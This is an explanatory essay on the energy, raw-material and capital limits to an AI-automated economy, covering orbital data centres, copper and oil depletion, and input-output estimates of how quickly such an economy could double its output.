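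Hein and Rudelle also consider reducing the sunlight that reaches Earth. They cite an estimate that about ten million tonnes of mirrors in space could block 2% of it. This would offset 2,400 terawatts of new heat and so triple the 1% allowance, an increase of about one and a half doublings. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would need no new technology, but its side effects are hard to predict and the spraying would have to continue for as long as the extra heat did.

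### Data centres in orbit

Another way to avoid heating the Earth is to use the energy in space. Computing suits this well because a satellite can collect sunlight, run the computation and send back only data. Beaming the power down to Earth would not help, since it would turn into heat here. Satellites built on Earth count as part of Earth's economy, so they could in principle raise the limit before anyone settled space.

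Nachtrieb and Smith call collecting solar energy in space the obvious next step if AI's energy demand keeps growing. Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that has reportedly been designing data centre technology for space (TechRepublic, *Nvidia Launches Space-Ready AI Platforms for Orbital Data Centers*). Blue Origin could profit from that conclusion, but the arithmetic behind the limits does not depend on it.

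Google estimates that a solar panel in orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground because some orbits are almost never in shadow, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*

Cooling is harder, because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and can only radiate it. The largest project, SpaceX's Starmind, would give each satellite an average of 175 kilowatts of computing power and a peak of 250. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that each would have 110 square metres of double-sided radiator. Radiators of that size would have to run at about 70 °C to shed 175 kilowatts. At peak power they would have to exceed 100 °C, which is close to the most that chips can tolerate. The design looks workable at average load, but it needs large radiators. Saxena (2026), in *As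 Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, gives a similar figure of about 1,200 square metres per megawatt, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiator.

The satellites must also be launched. SpaceX expects its reusable Starship rockets to carry millions of tonnes a year eventually, according to its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). If each tonne of satellite could support 100 kilowatts of computing, which is optimistic, a million tonnes a year would add 100 gigawatts a year, or 0.5% of the energy people use today. SpaceX has also promised to study how so many launches and re-entries would affect the atmosphere. Launches also release heat, and Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that a satellite must run long enough to make up for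 it.

Cost is a more immediate obstacle to computing in orbit. Rick Ward, whose company OrbitsEdge builds small computers for satellites, told a conference in November 2026 that computing there costs far more than on the ground, Saxena reports. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "the economics are poor today" but will improve, according to TechRepublic.

Projects to run AI chips in orbit were still small tests in 2026. In October, Google launched a satellite carrying four of its AI chips, which together have about as much computing power as one server. According to Scripps News, the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to shut down to cool. The startup Starcloud put a single NVIDIA H100 chip into orbit in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it.

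Starmind would be far larger, but SpaceX has not built it yet. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised up to one million of its satellites. Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed the plan, partly over the risk of collisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Live Trading News reports that SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite and until November 2040 to launch them all.

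The complete constellation would supply 175 gigawatts of computing on average, about three times what all data centres used in 2025. That is less than 1% of human energy use and about 1/7,000 of the 1,200 terawatts at which waste heat becomes a serious problem. Moving 1,200 terawatts of computing into orbit would take about seven billion such satellites. If industry on the ground doubled every year, launches would have to grow just as fast to make a difference, and steel mills and robot factories would still release their heat on Earth.

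## Which raw materials would run short

The heat limit is about six doublings of energy use away, and some raw materials would become scarce before then. Oil could run short after one or two doublings of the world's capital stock (its buildings, machines and infrastructure), and copper ore after about three. Whether a shortage stopped growth would depend on how much the next tonne cost and on what could replace the material.

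### Reserves and resources

A common way to estimate when a metal will run out is to divide its reserves by a year's production. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) lists world mine production of 23 million tonnes in 2025 and reserves of 980 million tonnes, so this estimate gives 43 years.

This method has a poor record. In 1970 copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Mines have since produced 712 million tonnes, yet reserves are now 3.5 times as large, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS (2026)). Reserves include only the ore that companies could mine at a profit at the time of the estimate. Drilling is expensive, so companies explore only as much ore as their business needs, and USGS compares reserves to a working inventory. Resources also include ore that might become profitable later and deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not found. For copper, Flanagan gives 1.5 billion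 tonnes in known deposits and 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones.

Companies tend to mine the cheapest ore first. As it runs out, the price rises until poorer deposits are worth mining. *On the global economic potentials and marginal costs of non-renewable resources* (2012) describes this as higher prices "unlocking" costlier resources. A material therefore becomes more expensive and rarely runs out on a particular date. The effect on growth depends on how steeply the cost rises.

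### Copper

The average grade of copper ore (the share of the rock that is copper) has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. In the first part of the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates how much further it would fall. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling the capital stock would therefore take roughly another 800 million tonnes, from poorer ore. Halving the grade doubles the rock a mine must dig and crush for each tonne of copper, so Binder assumes the capital needed per tonne is inversely proportional to the grade.

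| Size of economy | New copper needed (million tonnes) | Grade of ore | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 800 | 0.37% | 1.35 times |
| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The assumed rise in cost may be too steep. In Chile, ore grades fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, which should have raised the energy needed for each tonne by a third. But the mines' energy use rose by 46% while their output rose by 30%, so the energy used per tonne rose by only about 12%.

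The quantities in the last row are a bigger problem. A tenfold economy that used copper as today's does would need 7,200 million tonnes, but USGS expects only about 5,000 million to remain in all deposits, discovered and undiscovered. That would be enough for an economy about seven times today's size. Binder accepts that the extrapolation probably breaks down for a tenfold economy.

Mines would also have to expand quickly, because supplying 800 million tonnes in one year would take 35 times their present output. Mining capacity could therefore limit an economy that doubled every year long before the supply of ore did.

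### The mineralogical barrier

In ordinary copper ore, copper occurs in grains of a copper mineral, usually a sulphide. A mill crushes the rock, separates these grains and discards the rest. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper rarely forms such grains. Its atoms are scattered through the crystals of common minerals such as mica, where they take the place of other metals, and the only way to free them is to break down the crystals chemically. The geologist Brian Skinner called this change the mineralogical barrier.

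In *Earth resources*, Skinner (1979) estimated the energy needed to extract copper from common rock, based on the known energy needed to extract aluminium from clay. At a grade of 0.1%, copper from common rock takes about ten times as much energy as copper from sulphide ore of the same grade. It takes 46 times as much as copper from the 0.7% ore that was typical at the time, and at a grade of 0.01% about 460 times as much. Binder cites a jump of 100 to 1,000 times, which fits Skinner's figures only if it includes the fall in grade beyond the barrier as well as the change of mineral.

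At 460 times the energy per tonne, producing today's 23 million tonnes of copper a year from common rock would take about 40 terawatts, twice humanity's current energy use. Metal-rich nodules on the deep-sea floor would slightly delay the need to use common rock. The largest known field, in the Pacific, holds about 230 million tonnes of copper, or ten years of current production, and no one had mined it commercially by 2025.

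Replacing copper with aluminium would be much cheaper. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper, so a cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones, which most factories could accept. Smelting enough aluminium for conductors to replace all the copper mined each year would take only about 20 gigawatts of electricity. Some copper isn't used to carry electricity, but many of its other uses have substitutes too. Flanagan lists plastic for water pipes, optical fibre for telecommunications, and titanium and steel for heat exchangers.

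### Iron, aluminium and oil

Iron makes up 5.8% of the continental crust and aluminium 8%. Both form their own minerals in many common rocks, so neither has a barrier like copper's. The iron ores that companies mine contain between 30% and 65% iron. Given this range, Binder calculates that even an economy ten times larger would need at most 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne. The main constraint on aluminium is electricity, since smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours. The machinery of a fast-growing economy would be mostly steel, which is one of the least scarce materials.

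Oil is different because people burn most of it. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and Binder estimates that a third of this, roughly 500 billion, went into building today's capital stock. Companies could recover about 1,500 billion more barrels with current technology. An economy four times as large would need three more capital stocks like today's, which would use up all of that remaining oil.

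Even this is generous, because it leaves out the oil that vehicles, heating and chemical plants would use during the expansion. Binder puts the total at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels for the first doubling. At that rate, oil would run out when the economy was between 2.5 and 3 times its present size. The price would rise well before then, since oil from the Arctic costs about $90 a barrel to produce, compared with $27 from onshore fields in the Middle East.

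Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large, and coal a much larger one. Companies can already turn either into liquid fuel, though burning so much would warm the climate severely. The alternative is to run vehicles, furnaces and mines on electricity from solar or nuclear power. Binder finds that doing this with current technology would slow growth significantly, and by more than the depletion of any metal would.

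### Why costlier ore would slow growth only a little

Mining, including oil and gas, accounts for only about 1% of output. It matters more in an economy that puts everything into growth, since Binder estimates that it makes up roughly 4% of the supply chain for investment goods. If mines needed twice as much capital for each tonne, such an economy would need about 4% more capital to produce the same output and would grow about 4% more slowly.

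Binder's growth model gives a similar result. Worse metal ores lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, which adds roughly a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months. Binder thinks this overestimates the effect, because the model assumes manufacturers keep using the same materials even as prices rise.

A mineral's small share of world output limits the economic damage from scarcity only while its price rises by small multiples. A year's mined copper is worth about $220 billion at 2025 prices, or roughly 0.2% of world GDP. If the price tripled, few people would notice. If it rose a hundredfold and buyers still wanted the same amount, copper would cost a fifth of world GDP. Industries that rely on minerals also make up more than an eighth of the US economy, according to USGS, and many of them would have to stop if a mineral became unavailable. The effect on growth therefore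 stays small only if the world never has to cross the mineralogical barrier, which for copper means switching to aluminium in time.

### Materials for a very large solar build-out

An economy that ran on sunlight would need some much rarer elements. In a later part of the series, Binder adds up the materials for a solar power system made of thin plastic films, including its cables and batteries. The films use perovskites, crystals that absorb light so well that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. Dividing an element's world reserves by the amount needed per terawatt gives the system size, in terawatts, at which those reserves would run out.

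| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts (million tonnes) | World reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 0.19 or less | 60 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 |

People use about 20 terawatts today, and covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 6,000. Binder rounds the limits to 100 terawatts for iodine and caesium and 1,000 for tin, and concludes that copper would begin to run short only once panels covered most of the land. That conclusion holds only if companies find and mine the undiscovered copper deposits. Known deposits contain enough copper for about 1,700 terawatts of panels, which would cover less than a third of the land.

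The totals also leave out replacement panels. Binder designs the films to last a year, so the available elements would sustain far fewer panels unless factories recycled nearly all of the elements in old ones.

*The resource demands of multi-terawatt-scale perovskite tandem photovoltaics* (Wagner, Suo and colleagues, 2024) also identifies caesium as a serious risk for the same kind of solar cell. The world produces at most 50 tonnes of it a year, so today's mines would take about 6,000 years to supply enough for 100 terawatts of cells. Output is low mainly because few industries want caesium, and researchers have already made cells of this type without it.

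Iodine has no substitute in these cells. The oceans hold 90 billion tonnes of it, but at a concentration of 0.06 parts per million. Some seaweeds concentrate it to 0.45%, and extracting enough for 100 terawatts would take about two billion tonnes of seaweed. One of the two light-absorbing layers contains tin, so avoiding tin would require a different cell. Most of the nickel goes into the batteries, and the seabed nodules contain more nickel than all reserves on land.

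If caesium or iodine became too expensive, manufacturers could return to ordinary silicon panels, which need neither. Silicon makes up 27% of the Earth's crust. Silicon panels take much more energy to make, so a shortage of iodine would slow the growth of solar power without ending it.

### Whether substitution will keep working

Murphy argues that the past ease of finding resources is a poor guide to the future, because people have already used the resources that were easiest to reach. One great discovery, such as fossil fuels, also does not guarantee another. Murphy points out that researchers have identified no new source of energy in the past 50 years, though they had every reason to look. Skinner made a similar argument in 1979. He wrote that technology had "never had to face a real, global shortage of any material", though optimists based their confidence on two centuries of technological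 success.

Copper reserves have grown since then, which supports the optimists but is weak evidence about the barrier. Mines still work copper ore several times richer than 0.1%, so a lack of ore has not yet forced anyone to replace copper.

The two sides are partly discussing different amounts of growth. Murphy argues against the possibility of growth continuing for centuries, which would exhaust any material on Earth. Binder needs substitutes to last for only a few doublings, and substitutes for the bulk materials already exist, such as aluminium wire in place of copper.

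They also disagree about how much it matters if a machine has to use a worse material. Skinner called metals "the enzymes of industry" because a machine may need only a little of a metal but fail without it. The strongest magnets for electric motors contain dysprosium, a rare earth element found mixed with much larger amounts of other rare earths. Binder proposes mining 50 to 100 times as much rare earth as the dysprosium required and discarding the surplus. Magnets made without rare earths store only about a tenth as much energy. One type of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water, needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt of capacity. The world produces seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year, enough for about 20 gigawatts, but another type of electrolyser needs none.

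A reader of Binder's post raised gold and silver, which the analysis does not examine. The reader estimated that extracting both metals from common rock, in the amounts mines now produce, would cost more than the entire economy. The reader accepted that people would use less as prices rose, but noted that gold is fairly important in electronics.

Gold is less likely to run short than silver. Less than a tenth of mined gold goes into technology, according to Wagner and colleagues, and central banks hold large stocks that could supply electronics for a long time. By contrast, solar panels alone use about a tenth of the world's silver production. Copper can replace silver in many electrical contacts, but this adds to the demand for copper.

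Fast growth also weakens the optimists' case, because past substitutions took place in an economy that took decades to double. Suppose engineers needed five years to redesign motors around aluminium and build the factories to make them. At 3% annual growth, demand for copper would rise by about 16% in that time. In an economy that doubled every year, it would rise 32-fold, far beyond what the remaining copper ore could supply. Manufacturers would have to start switching before copper became scarce, when its price might still give them little reason to.

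## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

The world has enough energy and raw materials for its industry to double several times. How soon an automated economy reached that limit would depend on how quickly its factories, machines and robots could make more of themselves. The main estimates that assume today's production methods give a doubling time of one to two years, compared with more than 20 years at the world economy's recent growth rate.

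Growth could be this fast because it would no longer depend on the number of human workers. In standard growth models, doubling an economy's machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter. As machines accumulate, each new one adds less output, until all investment goes into replacing worn-out equipment. After that, output per worker rises only if technology improves.

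If factories could also make the workers, doubling the machines and robots together would double output, however large the economy already was. The growth rate would then follow a simple formula:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out each year

Suppose an economy reinvests everything, produces half the value of its capital each year and loses a tenth of that capital to wear. It grows at a continuously compounded rate of 40% a year and doubles in about 21 months. In this model, output per unit of capital doesn't fall as the economy expands, so growth could continue without new inventions.

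Economists call this an AK model, because output equals a constant, A, times the amount of capital, K. The economist Robin Hanson used it in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* to argue that an economy with artificial workers might double every month or so. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, but automating research alone might not. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that an AI workforce could bring increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input would more than double output.

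### Two quick estimates

The simplest way to estimate a doubling time is to divide the value of an industry's capital by the value of the new capital it could make in a year. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of machinery a year could in effect replace itself in a year. Davidson and Hadshar apply this to US manufacturing, which in 2022 used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value, and get about two years. (Their text prints the ratio upside down and the sums in billions, but two years is the right answer.)

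This ratio leaves out two effects that roughly cancel. New factories would start producing before the two years were up, which would shorten the doubling time to about 17 months. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to about 22 months.

Davidson and Hadshar further adjust their estimate of the doubling time. Labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of making capital goods, and robots would not be free either, but the two researchers think running factories day and night would more than make up for this. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, although very ambitious projects have taken less. The researchers also guess that highly capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final figure of a year or less depends heavily on that guess.

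They also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of making another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder assumes that manufacturers could mass-produce robots, as they do cars, for $30,000 each, and gets a payback time of six weeks.

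Robots could not multiply that fast. The $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes the robot, because manufacturers spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, their makers would need a second factory within a year, and the factory's share of the cost would rise tenfold. If the number doubled every two years, that share would rise fivefold. Even if the entire $100,000 were factory costs, a robot would cost $500,000 at the two-year pace, and it would earn nearly that much ($480,000) in two years.

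Building faster would also cost more. Factories usually take one or two years to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that these corrections raise the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers might then halve the cost of making a robot, bringing the estimate back to about a year or less. They trust this method less than the first one, and in their appendix they conclude more cautiously that initial doubling times would be "on the order of a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

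A robot's payback time is an unreliable guide to growth because the robot's earnings depend on workers being scarce. Once robots were plentiful, another one would add little unless it also had a machine to operate, a building to work in and a supply of steel. The whole economy's growth depends on all of these, as well as on mines and power stations, which manufacturing figures leave out.

### Input-output analysis

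Economists can trace the whole supply chain with an input-output table, a record of what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aircraft manufacturing includes the aluminium it uses, and the entry for aluminium includes the electricity used to make it. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilise for war.

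The mathematician John von Neumann published a model of growth in such a network in the late 1930s, according to *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012). He sought the highest constant rate at which the output of every good could keep up with the inputs needed for the next round of production. This self-reproduction rate is the fastest an economy can steadily grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

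A made-up economy with two industries, steel and machines, shows how to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. The steel mill and the machine workshop use the same kind of automatic machine.

- Each machine contains 10 tonnes of steel.
- A machine in the mill makes 20 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in the workshop makes one new machine a year.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

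To make 100 machines a year, the workshop needs 100 machines and 1,000 tonnes of steel. The mill needs 50 machines to make that steel, so the economy has 150 machines. Of the 100 new machines, 15 replace worn-out ones and 85 add to the stock. The growth rate is 85 ÷ 150, or 0.57 a year, and the economy doubles in 1.2 years.

The economy reaches this rate only with the right mix of industries, which here is one machine in the mill for every two in the workshop. If it divided the 150 machines equally, the mill would make twice as much steel as the workshop could use. The workshop would make only 75 machines, and growth would fall to 0.4 a year.

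Delays also slow growth. If each machine takes six months to install, the machines that start work today come from the smaller economy of six months ago. The growth rate g then satisfies g + 0.1 = 0.67 × e^(−0.5g), where e^(−0.5g) is the size of the economy six months ago relative to its size now. This lowers g from 0.57 to 0.44 a year.

Real industries all buy from one another, so nobody could trace the inputs by hand. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses the same bookkeeping in matrix form:

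x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is the output that industries use up in making other goods, such as the steel in the machines. Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital that every industry needs to grow at the rate g. The matrix B records how much capital each industry needs per unit of yearly output. For the machines in the two-industry economy, the equation is 100 = 0 + 15 + 150g, which again gives g = 0.57.

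We need to solve the equation for both the growth rate g and the mix of industries that can sustain it. Rearranging it gives (I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. This is an eigenvalue problem, because the matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹B turns the list x into a multiple of itself, and that multiple, 1/g, is the eigenvalue. If every industry depends directly or indirectly on every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees exactly one solution in which all outputs are positive.

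An economy that starts with a different mix can still approach this rate. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* finds that, under fairly general conditions, the best long-run plan goes through an initial transition and then follows the path of fastest growth. Today's economy has many shops and offices but few machine-tool factories, so that transition would take several years.

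### The result for the United States

Binder solved the equation for 398 US industries, using their 2017 production methods and adding the public roads, water systems and power plants they rely on. If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year. Most factories could run for longer. If every plant were staffed around the clock, as in wartime, and stopped only for maintenance and other necessary breaks, the rate would rise to 0.85. The US Census Bureau calls this emergency utilisation. Running every plant for all 168 hours of the week would raise the rate to 1.38, but real plants have to stop sometimes.

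A fully automated economy would have to buy robots and computers to replace its workers. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body, working nearly all the time, replaces about four full-time workers. The AI controlling it runs in a data centre. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a human brain, one server with eight AI chips could do the work of about 130 people, each working about 2,000 hours a year. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling, which is about what those people together earn in two and a half weeks.

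The table adds these costs and other allowances one at a time.

| Included in the estimate | Current hours | Emergency utilisation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

With all four rows included, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilisation and in nine months if plants never stop. Binder expects the true figure to lie in between. Robots could change tools and repair machines faster than people do, but equipment would still need to cool. Binder also assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however long they run. If wear is instead proportional to use, nine months is slightly too short. The free-labour rate would fall by about 0.09 a year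 for plants that never stop, but by only 0.025 at emergency utilisation.

Robots would make up 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, and data centres 0.5%. Construction and machinery would make up 37%, up from 6% today. Growth therefore depends much more on how quickly the economy can put up buildings and make ordinary machines than on robots.

Binder assumes that equipment takes an average of one month to become useful and buildings take six. At a growth rate of 0.59, the economy grows by a third in six months, so this delay effectively raises the cost of a building by a third. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a one-year project. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. If the average delay for buildings were two years, growth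 would be about a quarter slower.

Binder also tested what would happen if robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing. At emergency utilisation, before the allowances for mining and delays, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from about ten and a half months to a year and a half. This two-fifths drop in the growth rate is significant, although Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. Growth would still be far faster than today's.

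The test doesn't cover all the uncertainty about computing, either. On Carlsmith's range, matching a brain could take 100 times as much computing as the central estimate. Replacing a worker would then take computing hardware worth about five years' wages. Since AI chips last only a few years, machines might be no cheaper than people, in which case the assumption of full automation would fail. Replying to readers of the first part, Binder accepted that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth a lot, but expected those costs to fall quickly.

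Other rich countries have similar self-reproduction rates. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD countries, using coarser data on 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average is 0.54, the same as the US rate on this data. These countries use broadly similar technology, so the comparison mainly rules out an error peculiar to American statistics. Binder could not find reliable data for China but expects its rate to be somewhat higher, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

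The agreement between Binder's estimate and Davidson and Hadshar's is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's project, with suggesting the capital-ratio method. Both estimates also rely on US data on capital and output. Hanson's monthly doubling is much harder to reconcile with that data, since US manufacturing takes about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth.

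### Running on solar or nuclear power

The doubling time of 1.2 years probably applies only to an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels. Binder's allowance for costlier mining and fuel is meant to cover a switch to cleaner power as well, but it lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. The growth rate falls much further in a more detailed calculation in the same work, where electricity replaces fuel in every industry and a single technology supplies all the electricity.

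| Power supply | Growth rate at 2023 costs | Growth rate at projected 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | – |

Growth is slower because solar and nuclear plants need more capital per unit of electricity than today's mix of power stations, and the switch raises electricity demand by 42%. The table leaves out construction delays. If these slowed growth by the same proportion as in the main estimate, the economy would double in 1.6 to 1.8 years at 2030 costs. Binder likewise puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

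Even a doubling time of 1.2 years may be optimistic. A reader pointed out, and Binder accepted, that four hours of energy storage would not keep a solar-powered factory running through the night. Nuclear plants can run at night, but they usually take many years to build, far longer than the delays in the main estimate. For an economy that avoids fossil fuels and uses current production methods, a doubling time of about two years is better supported.

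### How much people would consume

All these growth rates assume that the economy reinvests everything. Suppose the workshop in the two-industry example used four-fifths of its capacity to make cars for households, about the share of output that Americans consume. It would make only 20 machines a year, and 15 of them would replace worn-out ones. The remaining five would increase the stock by about 3% a year, the world economy's current growth rate. Full automation would therefore not produce fast growth unless the owners of the machines reinvested a much larger share of output than people do now.

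They would have a strong reason to do so, because each factory could soon pay for another. Economists often estimate the resulting savings with the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. The economy grows at

(r − ρ) ÷ η

where r is the self-reproduction rate. The symbol ρ (rho) measures impatience, or how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait. The symbol η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

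Binder's results are consistent with a ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5. With these values, the economy grows at a rate of 0.32 a year at emergency utilisation, doubling in about 2.2 years, and at 0.57 a year with plants running all hours, doubling in about 1.2 years. It would reinvest between 54% and 60% of what remained after replacing worn-out capital.

Estimates of η range from about one to two, which gives doubling times of 1.4 to 2.8 years at emergency utilisation. An impatience of 10% a year is high for normal times, but Binder argues that rapid AI-driven growth might bring political instability or even a risk of human extinction. People who doubt they will live to enjoy their savings have less reason to save.

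Competition could push reinvestment higher than the Ramsey model predicts. If two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large as the second after two years. A country that feared its rival might therefore save more than its citizens would otherwise choose.

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that factories produce for people, so output cannot grow faster than people's demand for goods. Demand is unlikely to limit the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Beyond that, growth would depend on what the factories' owners wanted to build. Another reader suggested they might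 pursue arms races or projects to remake the world in the image of an ideology or religion, neither of which has an obvious stopping point.

### Production methods designed for cheap labour

The factories of 2017 suited an economy with expensive workers and low interest rates. If robots made labour cheap, firms would choose different methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how fast the economy could grow if firms used the best existing or historical methods for these new conditions. In the central estimate, the economy doubles every four to eight months, a continuous growth rate of one to two per year.

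The best-supported change is to remove everything that exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and the driver's cab on an excavator. Together with faster construction, this raises the growth rate to 0.88 at emergency utilisation. That figure assumes that builders match the fastest demonstrated speeds and lose no time to permits or other regulation, so it depends on politics as well as technology.

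AI could also bring ordinary plants closer to the productivity of the best. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes about a third of the variation between plants to factors that AI could supply, such as good management. This would increase growth only modestly, partly because some of the improvement saves labour, which would already be cheap.

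It is much less certain how far the economy could speed up by using less durable equipment. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when the economy grows slowly. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold in that time, so the machine would spend most of its life as a negligible part of the capital stock. A cheaper machine that wore out sooner could be a better investment. Nobody has measured how far manufacturers could trade durability for lower cost in each kind of equipment. Binder's upper limits are estimates by the AI model Claude and are not based on empirical data.

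The effect of replacing machinery with labour is also very uncertain. Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, so firms would use more of them and less of other equipment. The size of this shift depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists have estimated it from small changes in wages, and it may be different when the price of labour falls by more than 90%.

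All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28, or 1.41 with Claude's upper limits for equipment. At either rate, the doubling time is about six months.

Binder also looked for cheaper production methods among those used in the past. The self-reproduction rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because firms replaced workers with expensive machinery. That saved money when labour was costly, but once robots were cheap, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and less equipment could be the better choice. Binder identified 97 industries with products comparable over time and had a computer pick the best production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017.

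For products that Binder could compare in physical units such as tonnes, the older methods give a growth rate of 1.12 after removing what only human workers need. Including all 97 industries, and also assuming better management and less durable equipment, raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84. The higher figures rest on weaker evidence because many of the extra comparisons use inflation-adjusted prices. Two machines with the same adjusted price may not do the same job, especially if one is decades older.

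Delays also matter more as production becomes more efficient. If every machine in the two-industry economy did twice as much work, growth would rise from 0.57 to 1.23 without delays, but only from 0.44 to 0.80 with a six-month delay.

The range of four to eight months assumes full reinvestment. With the same savings behaviour as before, it becomes roughly six and a half to 14 months. Binder has not recalculated the effect of poorer ores and fuels for these methods. A doubling time of eight months with full reinvestment is plausible if AI can speed up construction as much as Binder assumes. A doubling time of four months would require several of the uncertain gains at once.

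### How far to trust these estimates

An input-output table records average purchases in an economy of a particular size and mix of industries. Binder applies the averages for 2017 to an economy in which machinery has 16 times its present share of output. New factories may need different inputs from the average existing one. The error could go either way, because mass production might make machines cheaper, but the industry might also run short of some specialised part. Leontief's successful steel forecast looked only five years ahead, and the US economy changed far less in that time than it would in Binder's scenario.

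The tables can also hide a bottleneck inside a broad category. The capital data cover only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder gives every industry in a group the same amount of capital per dollar of output. One reader argued that factories for the most advanced chips would be hard to double every year. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital and that expanding chip production could make up for its long lead times. But Binder admitted that a larger industry could hide a bottleneck in chips and had not investigated this in detail.

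The estimates also assume that capable robots already exist and are cheap. Making them in large numbers would take new supply chains as well as better AI. The most immediate constraint is the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let small motors move heavy limbs. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that current production of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year if they were used for nothing else. If each robot replaced four workers, each year's robots would replace two million, while billions of people do physical work.

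This shortage affects the start of the expansion much more than the long-run growth rate, since an automated economy could build more reducer factories. But it also makes the $30,000 price less certain. Denain and Rivière's figure assumes a fairly simple robot without dexterous hands, and robots with such hands could need three times as many reducers or more. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, but it cannot do most factory jobs. If an adequate robot cost $100,000, growth would still fall well within the range of Binder's tenfold test.

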